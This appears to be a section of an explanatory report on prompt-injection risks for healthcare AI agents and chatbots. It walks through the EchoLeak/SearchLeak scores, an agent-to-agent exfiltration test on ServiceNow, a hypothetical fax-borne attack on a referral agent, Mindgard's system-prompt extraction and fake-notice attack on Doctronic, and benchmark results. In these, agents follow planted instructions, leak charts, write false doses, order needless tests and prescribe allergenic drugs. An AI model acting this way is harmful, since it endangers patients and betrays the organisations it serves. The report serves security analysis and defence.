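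The click explains only part of the 2.8-point gap. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists a second score for EchoLeak, 7.5, based on the same assumptions as Microsoft's score for SearchLeak, except for the click. Both scores are for a simple attack over the network by someone without a login, and cover only the loss of confidential data within one system. On this basis, the click lowers the score by exactly one point. The rest of the gap comes from different assumptions about how far the damage from EchoLeak could extend.

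These scores also do not reflect whose data an attacker could steal. A flaw has the same base score whether the mailbox contains lunch menus or letters from an HIV clinic, so a hospital has to judge for itself how sensitive the data is.

### When one agent recruits another

In both Copilot flaws, a single assistant read the hostile text, found the data and produced the answer that leaked it. When agents can pass work to each other, one agent can read the hostile text while another has the tools to do the damage.

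Aaron Costello, then head of research at the security company AppOmni, demonstrated this on ServiceNow, a platform that organisations use to manage support tickets and other internal work. He gave an administrator access to two of its ready-made agents. One read and summarised support tickets, while the other could read, create and change records. He also created an ordinary user who could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's.

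Costello filed a ticket as the ordinary user, with hostile text in its description. When the administrator asked for help with the ticket, the first agent read the text and passed a task to the second. The second agent opened a ticket that the ordinary user was not allowed to see and copied its contents into the user's own ticket, where the user could read them.

The agents had the administrator's access because the administrator had started the interaction. The author of the hostile text could therefore use both that access and the second agent's tools. Someone who reviewed only the summarising agent might reasonably have considered it low-risk.

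No data left the platform in this test. A security team that monitored only emails and outside links would have missed the theft, because the stolen data went into a record that the attacker could already open. On a patient portal, an agent could similarly copy another patient's details into the attacker's own chart or message thread, where the attacker could read them after logging in normally.

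In other tests, Costello got agents to give an ordinary user the administrator role and to email the contents of records outside the organisation. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. The agents could find each other because of three default settings: the underlying model supported this feature, agents on the same channel joined the same team, and each agent was visible to the others.

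ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. In November, The Hacker News (2025) quoted him as saying that the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI". Customers are therefore responsible for changing the settings. Costello advises them to put agents with different tasks in separate teams and to require a person's approval before a tool changes records or sends email.

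AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents for this problem, and Costello chose the arrangement of agents himself. The test shows that the chain works under default settings, but it does not show how many organisations have a vulnerable combination. The AI Agent Index, a database hosted by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, classifies the finding as risk research, not an incident.

### Connectors to health records

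Agents also depend on the software that connects them to data. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a separate program called a server offers tools to the assistant. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) points out that a server can also send prompts to the model and receive its answers. An attacker who controls a server can therefore send hostile text to the model without anyone having to send a letter.

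*Securing the AI Agent* (2026) adds that MCP servers can have the same flaws as other software. In 2026, researchers at Akamai found several flaws, including SQL injection and missing login checks, in three popular MCP servers that connect assistants to databases. One received the maximum CVSS severity score of 10.

The 2026 case closest to a hospital's records involved HealthLake, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that stores health records in FHIR format. AWS's *CVE-2026-15643* (2026), published in July, describes a flaw in the MCP server that connects assistants to HealthLake. The server delivers long search results in pages and accepts a value that gives the address of the next page. It didn't check that this address belonged to HealthLake, so a logged-in attacker could supply a different one, and the server would send its temporary cloud credentials there. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15643*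 (2026) rates the flaw critical and lists versions before 0.0.14 as affected.

Running this server in read-only mode might not prevent false entries. TinyFish, a newsletter, quotes a warning from AWS that the mode restricts only the server's own tools. An attacker who stole the credentials could use them elsewhere with all the account's permissions, including any permission to write to the records.

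AWS describes this as an attack by a logged-in user, which is different from prompt injection. But prompt injection could plausibly cause the same attack through an assistant, because a model fills in values like this one when it writes a tool call. Hostile text in a referral letter might lead it to supply the attacker's address. That would combine prompt injection with an older kind of flaw, as SearchLeak did. This is an inference, not a demonstrated attack.

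FHIR has a feature called a subscription, which automatically sends data to a chosen address when a record changes. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-49120 Detail* reports that logged-in users of Medplum, a health records platform, could direct subscriptions to internal addresses they shouldn't have been able to reach, and expose credentials and patient records. No AI was involved, but an agent with permission to create subscriptions could set one up like this with one tool call, and data would keep flowing after the agent had finished its task.

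### One letter through the referral agent

The invented clinic's referral agent can cause serious harm even if none of its software has a flaw of this kind. Suppose an attacker faxes the clinic what looks like a routine cardiology referral for a real patient. The letter gives a return address for the referring practice, and its second page contains hostile text.

If the attacker wants other patients' charts, the attack could proceed as follows:

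1. The fax software turns the pages into text and places them in the agent's queue. No member of staff reads them first.
2. The agent reads the letter and follows the hostile text as though it were part of the referral.
3. It searches for other patients and opens their charts. The records system allows this because the service account can open all 200,000 charts.
4. The charts' contents enter the context window, where the letter still is.
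5. The agent writes a message containing this information and sends it to the return address, which belongs to the attacker.

Each action resembles the agent's normal work, since the agent searches charts and sends a message for every referral. The logs would show the attack through too many opened charts and a message to an unfamiliar address. The context window limits how many charts an attacker can steal with one letter, probably to far fewer than 200,000, but the attacker can send another letter.

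A false allergy entry takes fewer steps because nothing has to leave the clinic. The agent finds the patient's chart as usual, then writes in the referral note that she once had a severe reaction to penicillin.

This attack may not need prompt injection. Referral letters often list allergies, so an agent that copies a false one into the note is doing what the clinic asked. A filter that searched for hidden instructions would find nothing. A forged letter could also fool a member of staff, but they might know the referring practice well enough to notice something odd, or might phone to check.

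What happens next depends partly on where the agent can write. If it can change the structured allergy list, prescribing software may warn against penicillin whenever a clinician orders it. If it can write only notes, the software may not warn the clinician, but one who reads the note could still avoid the drug.

When the cardiologist's copilot later summarises the chart, it reads the allergy in a note from the clinic's own system, and nothing in the note shows that the information came from a stranger's fax. A rule that made the copilot cautious about outside documents wouldn't help, because the referral agent has already turned the outside text into an internal record. Costello's test had a similar weakness, since the second agent acted on a request from within its own team.

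### Required steps and alternative routes

Security engineers can draw an attack as a tree, with the attacker's goal at the top and the steps towards it below. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) uses these trees to analyse a healthcare assistant that works with patient records. The attacker must complete every step joined by AND, sometimes in a fixed order, but needs only one of those joined by OR.

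Once the hostile letter has arrived, stealing charts from the clinic takes three steps joined by AND. The agent has to follow the hostile text, open other patients' charts and send out their contents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that these steps succeed with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. If the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another, the chance that all three succeed is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, or 36%.

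The table shows how different changes affect this result.

| Situation | Chance that the theft succeeds |
|---|---|
| The clinic has no defence | 36% |
| The clinic halves the chance of the last step, from 0.9 to 0.45 | 18% |
| The clinic completely blocks any one of the three steps | 0% |
| The agent has two outbound channels, each of which works 90% of the time, and the attacker tries both | 39.6% |
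| The clinic blocks one of those two channels | 36% |

Blocking one of two channels barely helps, because the attacker can still use the other. In the example, it only returns the risk to its level when the agent had one channel.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. The same model makes all three decisions after reading the same letter, so a letter that succeeds at the first step may be more likely to succeed at the others. If the three numbers are each step's overall success rate, the chance that all three steps succeed could be anywhere between 20% and 50%. A tester can get the right answer, even if the steps are related, by measuring each step only in cases where the earlier steps succeeded and then multiplying the results.

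It can also be difficult to tell whether a defence has blocked a required step or only one alternative. Copilot had a list of approved image addresses, but Aim Labs found two services on it, Teams and SharePoint, that would pass a request to an outside server. The SharePoint route worked only if the employee first accepted an invitation from the attacker, but closing the Teams route alone would have left it open. The list that Ravia published in 2025 also included Bing, which Taler used for SearchLeak a year later. Any address on such a list could be used to send data out if its server will fetch content from elsewhere.

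Reddy and Gujral compare eight defences against the steps of EchoLeak, although they ran no experiments. They expect that separating outside text from internal data would stop the hostile instruction from reaching that data, but they also list this defence as failing against the final step, which sends the stolen data out. Both judgements can be right only if the separation sometimes fails, because otherwise there would be no stolen data to send.

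Nagaraja and Bahsi score each step by how easy it is to exploit, using part of the CVSS formula, rather than multiplying probabilities. When an attacker needs only one of several steps, they take the highest score, because the attacker can choose the easiest step. When every step is required, they take the lowest, because the hardest step limits the attacker.

In Nagaraja and Bahsi's prompt injection example, the attacker first needs control over what reaches the assistant, which can come from a stolen login, an infected computer, a malicious user, a stolen software key, or interception of the connection. The attacker then has to carry out the injection itself. The path starts with a score of 3.89, the highest that this part of the formula allows. Making the injection step harder reduces the score to 2.22, while hardening all five entry routes reduces it to 1.62. Doing both also gives 1.62,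 no better than hardening the entry routes alone. Nagaraja and Bahsi report only a limited benefit from hardening a single entry route.

Their method can make a partial defence look too effective. If at least half of the entry routes become more complex, the formula also treats the injection step as more complex. In one of their simplified examples, hardening one of two routes lowers the score for the whole path, even though an attacker could still use the other route as before. They call the rule for ties conservative, but it errs towards overrating the defence.

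The tree also omits the easiest way into the referral clinic, which is to send a fax. The clinic accepts letters from anyone, so the attacker doesn't need a stolen login or an infected computer. Stronger passwords and better-protected computers are worthwhile for other reasons, but they wouldn't make this attack harder.

The clinic can't realistically block every route a hostile letter might take, since its work depends on receiving letters. However the letter arrives, stealing other patients' charts requires the agent to open charts unrelated to the referral, so the clinic could block that step instead. This wouldn't prevent the false allergy entry, because that attack only requires the agent to open the chart named in the letter.

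## Can a patient talk a chatbot into a false medical record or prescription?

The false penicillin allergy in the clinic's chart came from a stranger's fax. A patient can get false text into a record more directly by typing it to a chatbot that writes notes for physicians. Some patients might do this to get a drug that a physician would otherwise refuse. A relative or thief with the patient's login might do it to cause harm.

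The best-documented case involves Doctronic, a New York company with two products that are easy to confuse. One is a free public chatbot that answers health questions and can connect users with a physician for a video visit. The other renews prescriptions in Utah, where the state has agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against the company during a trial that began in January 2026. Mindgard, a London company that sells security testing for AI systems, tested the public chatbot that same month. The headline of the first news report, Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*, blurs the two products, but the article explains which one Mindgard tested.

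### How a false dose reached the physician's summary

Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* describes a three-stage attack. The researchers first got the chatbot to recite its system prompt. The prompt included an emphatic rule against revealing it, but the model stopped applying the rule when the researchers made their messages look as though they didn't come from a user. They obtained about sixty pages of instructions, with one set for a coordinator that directs each conversation and eight for the specialist "experts" it can call on.

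A leaked system prompt shows an attacker which rules the developers worried about, though it doesn't expose any patient's data. The researchers also learned from the prompt that the model's knowledge ended in June 2024, so an announcement dated 2026 would not contradict anything the model had learned.

The researchers then invented official notices from medical regulators that don't exist and presented them as updates to the chatbot's knowledge. The chatbot accepted one that withdrew approval for COVID-19 vaccines and another that tripled the standard starting dose of OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller.

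Finally, a researcher posed as a patient with chronic back pain and asked for the standard dose. The request looked modest, but the false notice had already tripled the dose that the chatbot treated as standard. When the researcher asked to see a physician, the chatbot wrote a summary for the visit that recommended starting him on the tripled dose. Doctronic had a filter that closed harmful conversations, but users could return to them through another part of the site.

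The chatbot recommended an excessive starting dose for an invented patient, and no pharmacy received a prescription, so Axios slightly overstates the result when it describes it as tripling a patient's prescribed dose. Mindgard says the test did not affect any real consultation, so it can't show whether a physician would have followed the recommendation. Mindgard also concedes that American physicians can't prescribe OxyContin without seeing the patient in person.

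A lie told through the chatbot is more convincing than one told directly to the physician, because of where the chatbot puts it in the summary. The summary was a SOAP note, a standard clinical format with sections for subjective information, objective findings, assessment and plan. Patients' statements normally go under "subjective", and physicians know that nobody has verified them. The tripled dose appeared in the assessment and plan, where a physician expects a clinical judgement. The physician might also have little time to question it, because according to the system prompt, physicians were available within 10 to 15 minutes of booking.

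### The summary outlasted the conversation

The false notice affected only the conversation in which the researchers supplied it. They hadn't changed the underlying model, so another patient who opened the chatbot would have got the usual dose.

According to Mindgard, Doctronic's software stored the summary and added it as medical history to the system prompt in the same patient's later conversations. The researchers found the tripled dose in that history without repeating the attack. They point out that a patient could also delete the original conversation, leaving a recommendation that seems to have come from Doctronic itself.

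This makes the summary the most important part of the case. In the first conversation, the false dose is a claim in a user's message, and a well-trained model might not accept it. The summary restates the dose in the chatbot's own clinical language and becomes part of the system prompt for the next conversation, so the user no longer has to make the claim.

Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, replied in MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* that Mindgard had produced unsafe text in a single session and had not changed how the system worked for other users. Mindgard agrees about other users, but its claim about stored summaries concerns the same patient's later sessions. Pavelle doesn't address that claim in his published comments. No outside researcher appears to have reproduced the finding about stored summaries, so the only evidence for it is Mindgard's own account.

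The invented clinic would face the same problem if it added a chatbot that interviewed patients before their appointments. The clinic could label what patients say as their own statements, keep the original conversation even if the patient deletes their copy, and ask a clinician to confirm any drug or dose before the chatbot's summary becomes part of the history. A patient could still lie, but anyone who later read the record would know the information came from the patient.

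### Doctronic's defence

Mindgard reported its findings to Doctronic on 23 January. A staff member replied that the company had passed them to an internal team. Doctronic's support system then closed the ticket twice, the second time after Mindgard objected that the problem remained. Mindgard published its findings on 3 March. The researchers told Axios that the flaws were still there, and neither Axios nor MedCity News reports a fix.

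Doctronic and Utah's AI office say that the findings do not apply to the prescription pilot, because it uses a different system. The procedure in Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is certainly stricter than a conversation with the public chatbot:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside verification company.
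2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the name, drug and dose.
3. The system looks up the patient's prescriptions in Surescripts, a national source of pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it sends the case to a physician.
4. The AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, changes in health and recent laboratory tests.
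5. The AI either recommends renewal or refers the case to a physician. In the first phase, a physician also reviews every recommended renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.

The system is allowed to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled drugs such as opioids. Doctronic says 190 drugs are permitted, but the list attached to the agreement has 192 entries. Pavelle says the system checks doses and drug interactions against outside clinical databases.

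Limits like these can be very effective if ordinary code enforces them. Suppose Mindgard's method worked on the pilot's model, and the model wrote a tool call for OxyContin at three times the usual dose. A short program could check the drug against the permitted list and reject the call. It could also reject a permitted drug if the patient had no earlier prescription for it or the dose had changed.

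Whether a patient can get a false prescription this way depends on where the system checks the drug against its list of permitted drugs. If the list is in the system prompt, a manipulated model might ignore it. Pavelle says that the chatbot cannot alter the code that enforces the list, and that a researcher could at most get the chatbot to claim it had prescribed something. A well-built system would work this way, but Doctronic has not published an outside test of the code. The contract bans other drugs, but that doesn't show how well the software enforces the ban.

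Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told MedCity News that his company "would not be able to prove or disprove" that another version of the chatbot exists. Mindgard therefore has no direct evidence about the pilot. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes a separate website for the Utah program. This supports Doctronic's account, although two websites can share a model or stored summaries. The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026) calls the difference between the systems reassuring but not conclusive, which seems fair.

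The defence also barely applies to the product that Mindgard tested. The agreement covers only prescription renewals in Utah and excludes everything else on Doctronic's website. Pavelle told Axios that a licensed physician reviews every prescription in the rest of the country, and that all Doctronic programs exclude controlled drugs, whatever appears in a conversation or note. That exclusion would stop the OxyContin prescription, but if the false summary concerned an uncontrolled drug, the main safeguard would be the physician, whom the summary is likely to mislead.

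### The right drug for the wrong patient

The pilot's fixed limits control which drug and dose a patient can get. They cannot establish whether the patient should still be taking it.

A patient who takes the blood thinner apixaban could develop a bleeding stomach ulcer after her last prescription, then tell the system that nothing has changed. Her identity is genuine, the drug is on the permitted list and the dose matches the pharmacy record, so the renewal would pass every fixed check and could still cause a serious bleed. She would not need to know about prompt injection. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads Utah's medical licensing board, raised the danger of blood thinners and ulcers with the Associated Press, speaking for himself.

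Pavelle says medications in the pilot come from "the patient's medical records", but these records are limited. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that Surescripts shows which drugs pharmacies have dispensed. A full health record could also contain kidney tests, new diagnoses, allergic reactions, or a note that a specialist had stopped the drug. Without a full record, the system has to rely on the patient for much of this information.

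The memorandum argues that ordinary renewals are often no better informed than the chatbot's. Clinicians approve refills from a queue, sometimes with little individual review, and Utah's pharmacists can supply an emergency refill from what they have on file. The comparison is reasonable because a patient can lie to clinicians and pharmacists too. But the memorandum also acknowledges that pharmacists may know the patient and emergency physicians can examine them, while a chatbot can do neither. It adds that missing information matters most in long-term treatment of chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

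Physician review helps less with this problem than it might seem, because the physician judges the case from information the AI gathered. If the patient gives a false history, the physician and the AI may both approve the renewal, and the trial will count their shared mistake as agreement.

Pavelle doubts there is a large black market for statins, and he is probably right that few people would attack the pilot to resell its drugs. A patient might withhold information for a more ordinary reason, because they are anxious to keep taking a familiar medicine.

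### What the pilot's results can show

In May, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the percentages at each stage, and multiplying them shows what happened to a typical 100 requests.

| AI's decision | Physician's opinion | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 65.5 |
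| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information | 6.5 |
| Referred to a physician | Agreed | 19.3 |
| Referred to a physician | Thought the AI was too cautious | 8.7 |

The second row matters most for the later phases. Without prior review, those 6.5 requests would have gone to a pharmacy even though the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory test. A second physician reviewed these cases and mostly considered the extra information unnecessary. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that 97% of the recommended renewals were approved by at least one of the two physicians. This measure is lenient because a renewal counts as appropriate even if one of them disagreed.

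The sample was small, and the reviewing physicians work for Doctronic. Utah has started an independent review, and its slides also list outside validation of Doctronic's reported data. Until those results are public, no independent evidence supports the agreement rates. The company's earlier claim that its treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases comes from a paper by its own scientists that had no independent review.

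None of these figures measures resistance to manipulation. The benchmarks in the agreement cover matters such as approval rates, agreement with physicians and technical success. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. The office acknowledged Mindgard's findings and concluded that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to "typical users". That may be true, but it does not cover people who try to manipulate the chatbot, for example by inventing a medical regulator. Doctronic says it runs its own adversarial tests, and their results would be more relevant here.

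### The pilot since Mindgard's report

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on 20 April, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, which asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials argued that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every renewal, an argument that applies only to the first phase.

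The state's AI office proposed in its May memorandum that Doctronic remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and ask patients about bleeding before each renewal of apixaban and two similar drugs. A patient who reported any warning sign would go to a physician. These questions would help honest patients who hadn't realised that a symptom mattered. The office also proposed requiring current laboratory results for these drugs, which would be harder for a dishonest patient to get around.

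The office also recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full health records or have a free video visit instead. It was reluctant to make either compulsory because, by one estimate, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and the pilot is partly meant for them. As a result, a patient with something to hide can decline both. According to its later slides, the state has improved the requirements for records, clarified the terms on liability and removed one drug from the list.

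The pilot moved more slowly than planned. Under the agreement, the first phase would cover 250 patients. For the next 1,000, physicians would review renewals only after the prescriptions had gone out, and in the final phase 5 to 10% of renewals would be checked. In July the company still expected to fully automate renewals soon, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. But Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report from October, says a physician still has to approve every renewal.

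Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots that Utah announced on 5 October. One, from August AI, renews existing prescriptions much as Doctronic does. Another, from Nolla Health, can issue a patient's first prescription for acne treatment, based on photographs of the face. The acne drugs are all applied to the skin, so a mistake should usually do less harm than one with a blood thinner. But the software has no earlier prescription to compare with, so its decision depends more on what the patient submits.

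In the first phase, two physicians review each of Nolla's prescriptions. To move to the next phase, the system must agree with them in at least 95% of cases and never miss a patient it should have referred to a physician. Neither condition requires testing the system with faked photographs or false answers.

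## How often do attacks succeed when researchers test them?

An attack can produce an unsafe sentence, an unsafe tool call or harm to a patient, and one doesn't always lead to the next. Suppose a hostile letter leads the invented clinic's referral agent to write the unsafe sentence that a patient's chest pain is harmless. If the agent then books her a routine appointment instead of an urgent one, it has made an unsafe tool call. If she has a heart attack while she waits, the attack has harmed her, but a cardiologist who reads the original letter in time could prevent that.

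Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the outcome the attacker wanted. In recent tests this rate has ranged from 0% to 100%. Much of the variation comes from which outcome the researchers counted, how they chose their attacks, and what the model would have done without an attack. The tests below are all simulations, so none directly measured harm to patients.

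### Unsafe advice in a conversation

Lee and colleagues reported a 94.4% attack success rate in *JAMA Network Open* in December 2025, counting an attack as successful if the chatbot wrote an unsafe recommendation. They wrote 12 scenarios in which a simulated patient asks a chatbot about a complaint such as a headache, a cough or nausea in pregnancy. The attacker tried to make the chatbot recommend something unsuitable, such as red ginseng, the opioid oxycodone, or thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects. The researchers tested three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku.

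Each conversation had six turns. At the third turn, software added hostile text to the patient's message, which in some scenarios included invented studies or guidelines as evidence. The attack succeeded if the chatbot made the unsafe recommendation at the fourth turn. Lee and colleagues ran every scenario on each model three times with the attack and three times without it, for a total of 108 attacked conversations and 108 controls. The attack succeeded in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini gave the unsafe advice every time, and Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36 conversations. In the controls, the chatbots made an unsafe recommendation four times.

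At the fifth turn, the simulated patient asked whether the treatment was safe. The chatbots still gave the unsafe recommendation at the sixth turn in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations (69.4%). A patient who asks about safety may therefore not get a correction. The result is weaker for opioids, where the advice persisted in 18 of 36 attacked conversations and the chatbots also repeated mildly inappropriate advice in 10 of 36 controls.

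The overall figure combines attacks that differ widely in danger. By the paper's count, 45 of the 108 attacks promoted red ginseng, and all 45 succeeded. Recommending ginseng for high blood pressure is bad advice, but it is much less dangerous than recommending thalidomide in pregnancy, which Claude 3 Haiku refused to do in all three attempts. The paper also gives success rates by level of harm, but these don't match its list of scenarios. It lists four scenarios with high harm and five with extremely high harm, which would mean 36 and 45 attacks, but the results give 45 and 36. The labels may have been swapped. The overall figure doesn't depend on them, so it is safer to use.

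In October 2025 the researchers tried the thalidomide scenario on three larger models, with the hostile text in the patient's first message. The attack succeeded in all five attempts on both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. None of the models recommended thalidomide in the controls. The larger models did not reliably resist the attack, but five attempts per model are too few to give a precise success rate. For five successes in five attempts, the usual 95% confidence interval extends down to 48%.

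This follow-up also gives the attacker a considerable advantage, because it assumes that hostile code is already running in the patient's browser and can change messages before they reach the model. Such code could probably also change the chatbot's answer on the screen without manipulating the model. The chatbots had no tools, so the study can't show how often an attack would alter a record or an order.

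### What the model would have done anyway

A high attack success rate means little unless we know how often the model gives the same answer without an attack. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave models real patients' notes with either a normal prompt or a malicious one. The malicious prompt raised the share of patients for whom GPT-4o recommended a CT scan from 64% to 90%. It had a much larger effect on recommendations of dangerous drug combinations, which rose from 1% of patients to 61%.

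The comparison can also show that a model already performed so badly that an attack could do little further harm. Llama 2 70B, an older model, recommended vaccination for only 8% of patients without any attack, and the malicious prompt reduced this to 0.5%.

Yang and colleagues dealt with this by defining success as a change from the model's normal answer. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) similarly counts only the questions that a model answered correctly before the researchers added a false cue. But a model's answers vary from one run to the next, so some would have become wrong on a second attempt even without the cue. The paper acknowledges that this raises the measured success rate.

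### When a successful attack does little harm

Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, tried to separate successful attacks from dangerous ones. Their benchmark contains 9,697 medical cases, of which 1,226 are attacks and the rest are ordinary or ambiguous questions. In 644 of the attacks, the hostile text is in the user's question. In the other 582, it is in a document the model retrieved, such as a false update to a treatment guideline.

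The researchers tested 13 openly available models on a part of the benchmark set aside for testing. Another model graded the severity of each answer from 0 to 4. An attack counted as successful if the answer scored at least 2, and as severe clinical harm if it scored at least 3. The table shows the results for three of the models without any added defence.

| Model | Question attacks: success | Question attacks: severe harm | Document attacks: success | Document attacks: severe harm |
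|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 79.1% | 68.7% | 59.4% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.0% | 86.6% | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| MMed-Llama 3 8B | 97.0% | 94.0% | 92.2% | 64.1% |

Attacks through documents succeeded equally often against Qwen and Llama, but Qwen gave one severely harmful answer and Llama gave 24, assuming 64 test cases per model, which fits the percentages. Most of Qwen's failures had a severity of 2. According to Lee, Jang and Choi, failures at this level more often involve how an answer presents or cites its evidence than dangerous treatment instructions. When the hostile text was in the question, the rates of successful attacks and severely harmful answers were much closer, because a successful attack usually produced a concrete and harmful decision about a drug, a dose or the urgency of care.

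Under document attacks, the six models trained on medical text gave severely harmful answers in 22% to 64% of cases, compared with 2% to 38% for the seven general models. The models also differ in size and age, so medical training may not explain the higher rates. All 13 are older than the models a hospital would probably buy today.

The exact percentages should be treated with some caution. About 27% of the grader's verdicts on attacked cases were unreadable, and the researchers counted all of these as unsafe. This raises both rates by the same amount, so it doesn't explain the gap between them. When other models regraded the document attacks, they agreed with the first grader about severe harm in only 75% to 79% of cases. The document tests also give the model the hostile document directly, so they don't account for the chance that a search would have missed it.

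"Severe harm" here is still a judgement about text. No patient followed the advice, and no clinician had the opportunity to reject it.

### Agents that work in records

Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, attacked a working application that writes medical reports, including reports on whether a patient has Covid-19. He put hostile text in either a retrieved record or a free-text field of the patient's own record. He ran 20 attack scenarios once by each route on each of five small models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. Before he changed the application's design, 31% of attacks through the retrieved record succeeded, as did 42% of those through the free-text field.

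Attacks aimed at something outside the report, such as disclosing data or misusing a tool, succeeded 21.7% of the time, so attacks on the report's content must have succeeded more often. An altered diagnosis is also harder to notice than a stolen record because, as Kearns points out, the altered report looks like any other.

The most detailed results for medical agents come from the DecodingTrust-Agent platform, where Chen and colleagues built a simulated hospital. Agents there have 22 tools for working with patients, diagnoses, tests, prescriptions and bills. After each attack, a program checks the state of the simulated systems, and the attack counts as successful only if the agent did what the attacker wanted.

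The researchers tested each agent with indirect attacks, carefully designed direct attacks, and undisguised requests to do the harmful thing. The first column of the table names the agent framework (the software that runs the loop of tool calls) and the model it uses.

| Framework and model | Ordinary tasks completed | Indirect attacks succeeded | Plain harmful requests succeeded | Direct attacks succeeded |
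|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 37.5% | 15.1% | 60.4% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 66.3% | 47.2% | 27.9% | 71.1% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-OSS-120B | 35.8% | 62.1% | 23.3% | 61.3% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 57.8% | 16.6% | 12.9% | 54.7% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 66.4% | 51.7% | 21.7% | 75.1% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.9% | 49.1% | 19.6% | 62.7% |
| OpenClaw, Opus 4.6 | 69.3% | 22.9% | 14.2% | 50.7% |
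| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 68.4% | 48.2% | 10.8% | 43.1% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 91.0% | 19.1% | not given | 30.4% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 91.0% | 65.9% | not given | 81.0% |

Direct attacks succeeded more often than indirect ones against eight of the ten agents. But no users type to the invented clinic's referral agent, so the column for indirect attacks is the relevant one for the clinic.

Chen and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that newer models do clinical work better but are hardly more secure. The success rate of indirect attacks was about ten percentage points lower for GPT-5.4 than for GPT-5.2. In OpenClaw, it was 48.2% for GPT-5.2 and 19.1% for GPT-5.5. Despite this improvement, an agent that follows nearly one in five planted instructions is still unsafe to use on patient records without supervision.

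The framework had a less consistent effect. With GPT-5.2, moving from OpenAI's framework to OpenClaw reduced the success of direct attacks from 71.1% to 43.1% but made no real difference to indirect attacks. A hospital therefore can't assume that a framework that resists attacks from users will also resist attacks hidden in documents.

The averages also conceal large differences between types of harm. The next table gives the lowest and highest rates among the first eight agents.

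| What the attacker wanted | Indirect attacks | Plain requests | Direct attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong diagnosis | 11–93% | 3–40% | 28–86% |
| An unnecessary, expensive test | 0–92% | 0–70% | 24–93% |
| An excessive number of tests | 0–36% | 0–7% | 18–75% |
| A needlessly expensive drug | 31–93% | 10–20% | 70–93% |
| A drug to which the patient is allergic | 10–70% | 23–67% | 47–87% |
| Upcoding, a bill for a costlier service than the patient received | 8–88% | 3–60% | 13–75% |
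| High-cost billing | 11–89% | 13–50% | 57–93% |
| Unnecessary use of personal information | 0–57% | 0% | 0–93% |

Attacks that raised costs were among the most successful. In one example, a user asked an agent running on GPT-5.4 to diagnose a patient with rectal bleeding. The description of a testing tool contained a false hospital policy that required advanced tests. The agent correctly diagnosed haemorrhoids, which a simple examination had already shown, but it also ordered a colonoscopy and an MRI scan. Nothing the agent wrote was unsafe, so a reviewer who checked only the diagnosis would have missed the two unsafe tool calls.

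Agents were better at resisting attempts to make them order too many tests, perhaps because a long list of orders looks odd while one more scan can seem reasonable. They still failed in some cases. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, had a system prompt that prohibited ordering ten or more tests for a patient. After a user presented the session as a training exercise, the agent ordered 34 tests for a 17-year-old with wrist pain and chills.

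The allergy results are the most worrying for patients. When a user simply asked for a drug to which the patient was allergic, the agents prescribed it in about 47% of cases on average. The researchers suggest that the agents accepted the request as a plausible clinical judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code prescribed the drug in 66.7% of cases when simply asked, and in 86.7% under a designed attack. Most of the risk was therefore present without an attack, and a check for hidden instructions wouldn't remove it.

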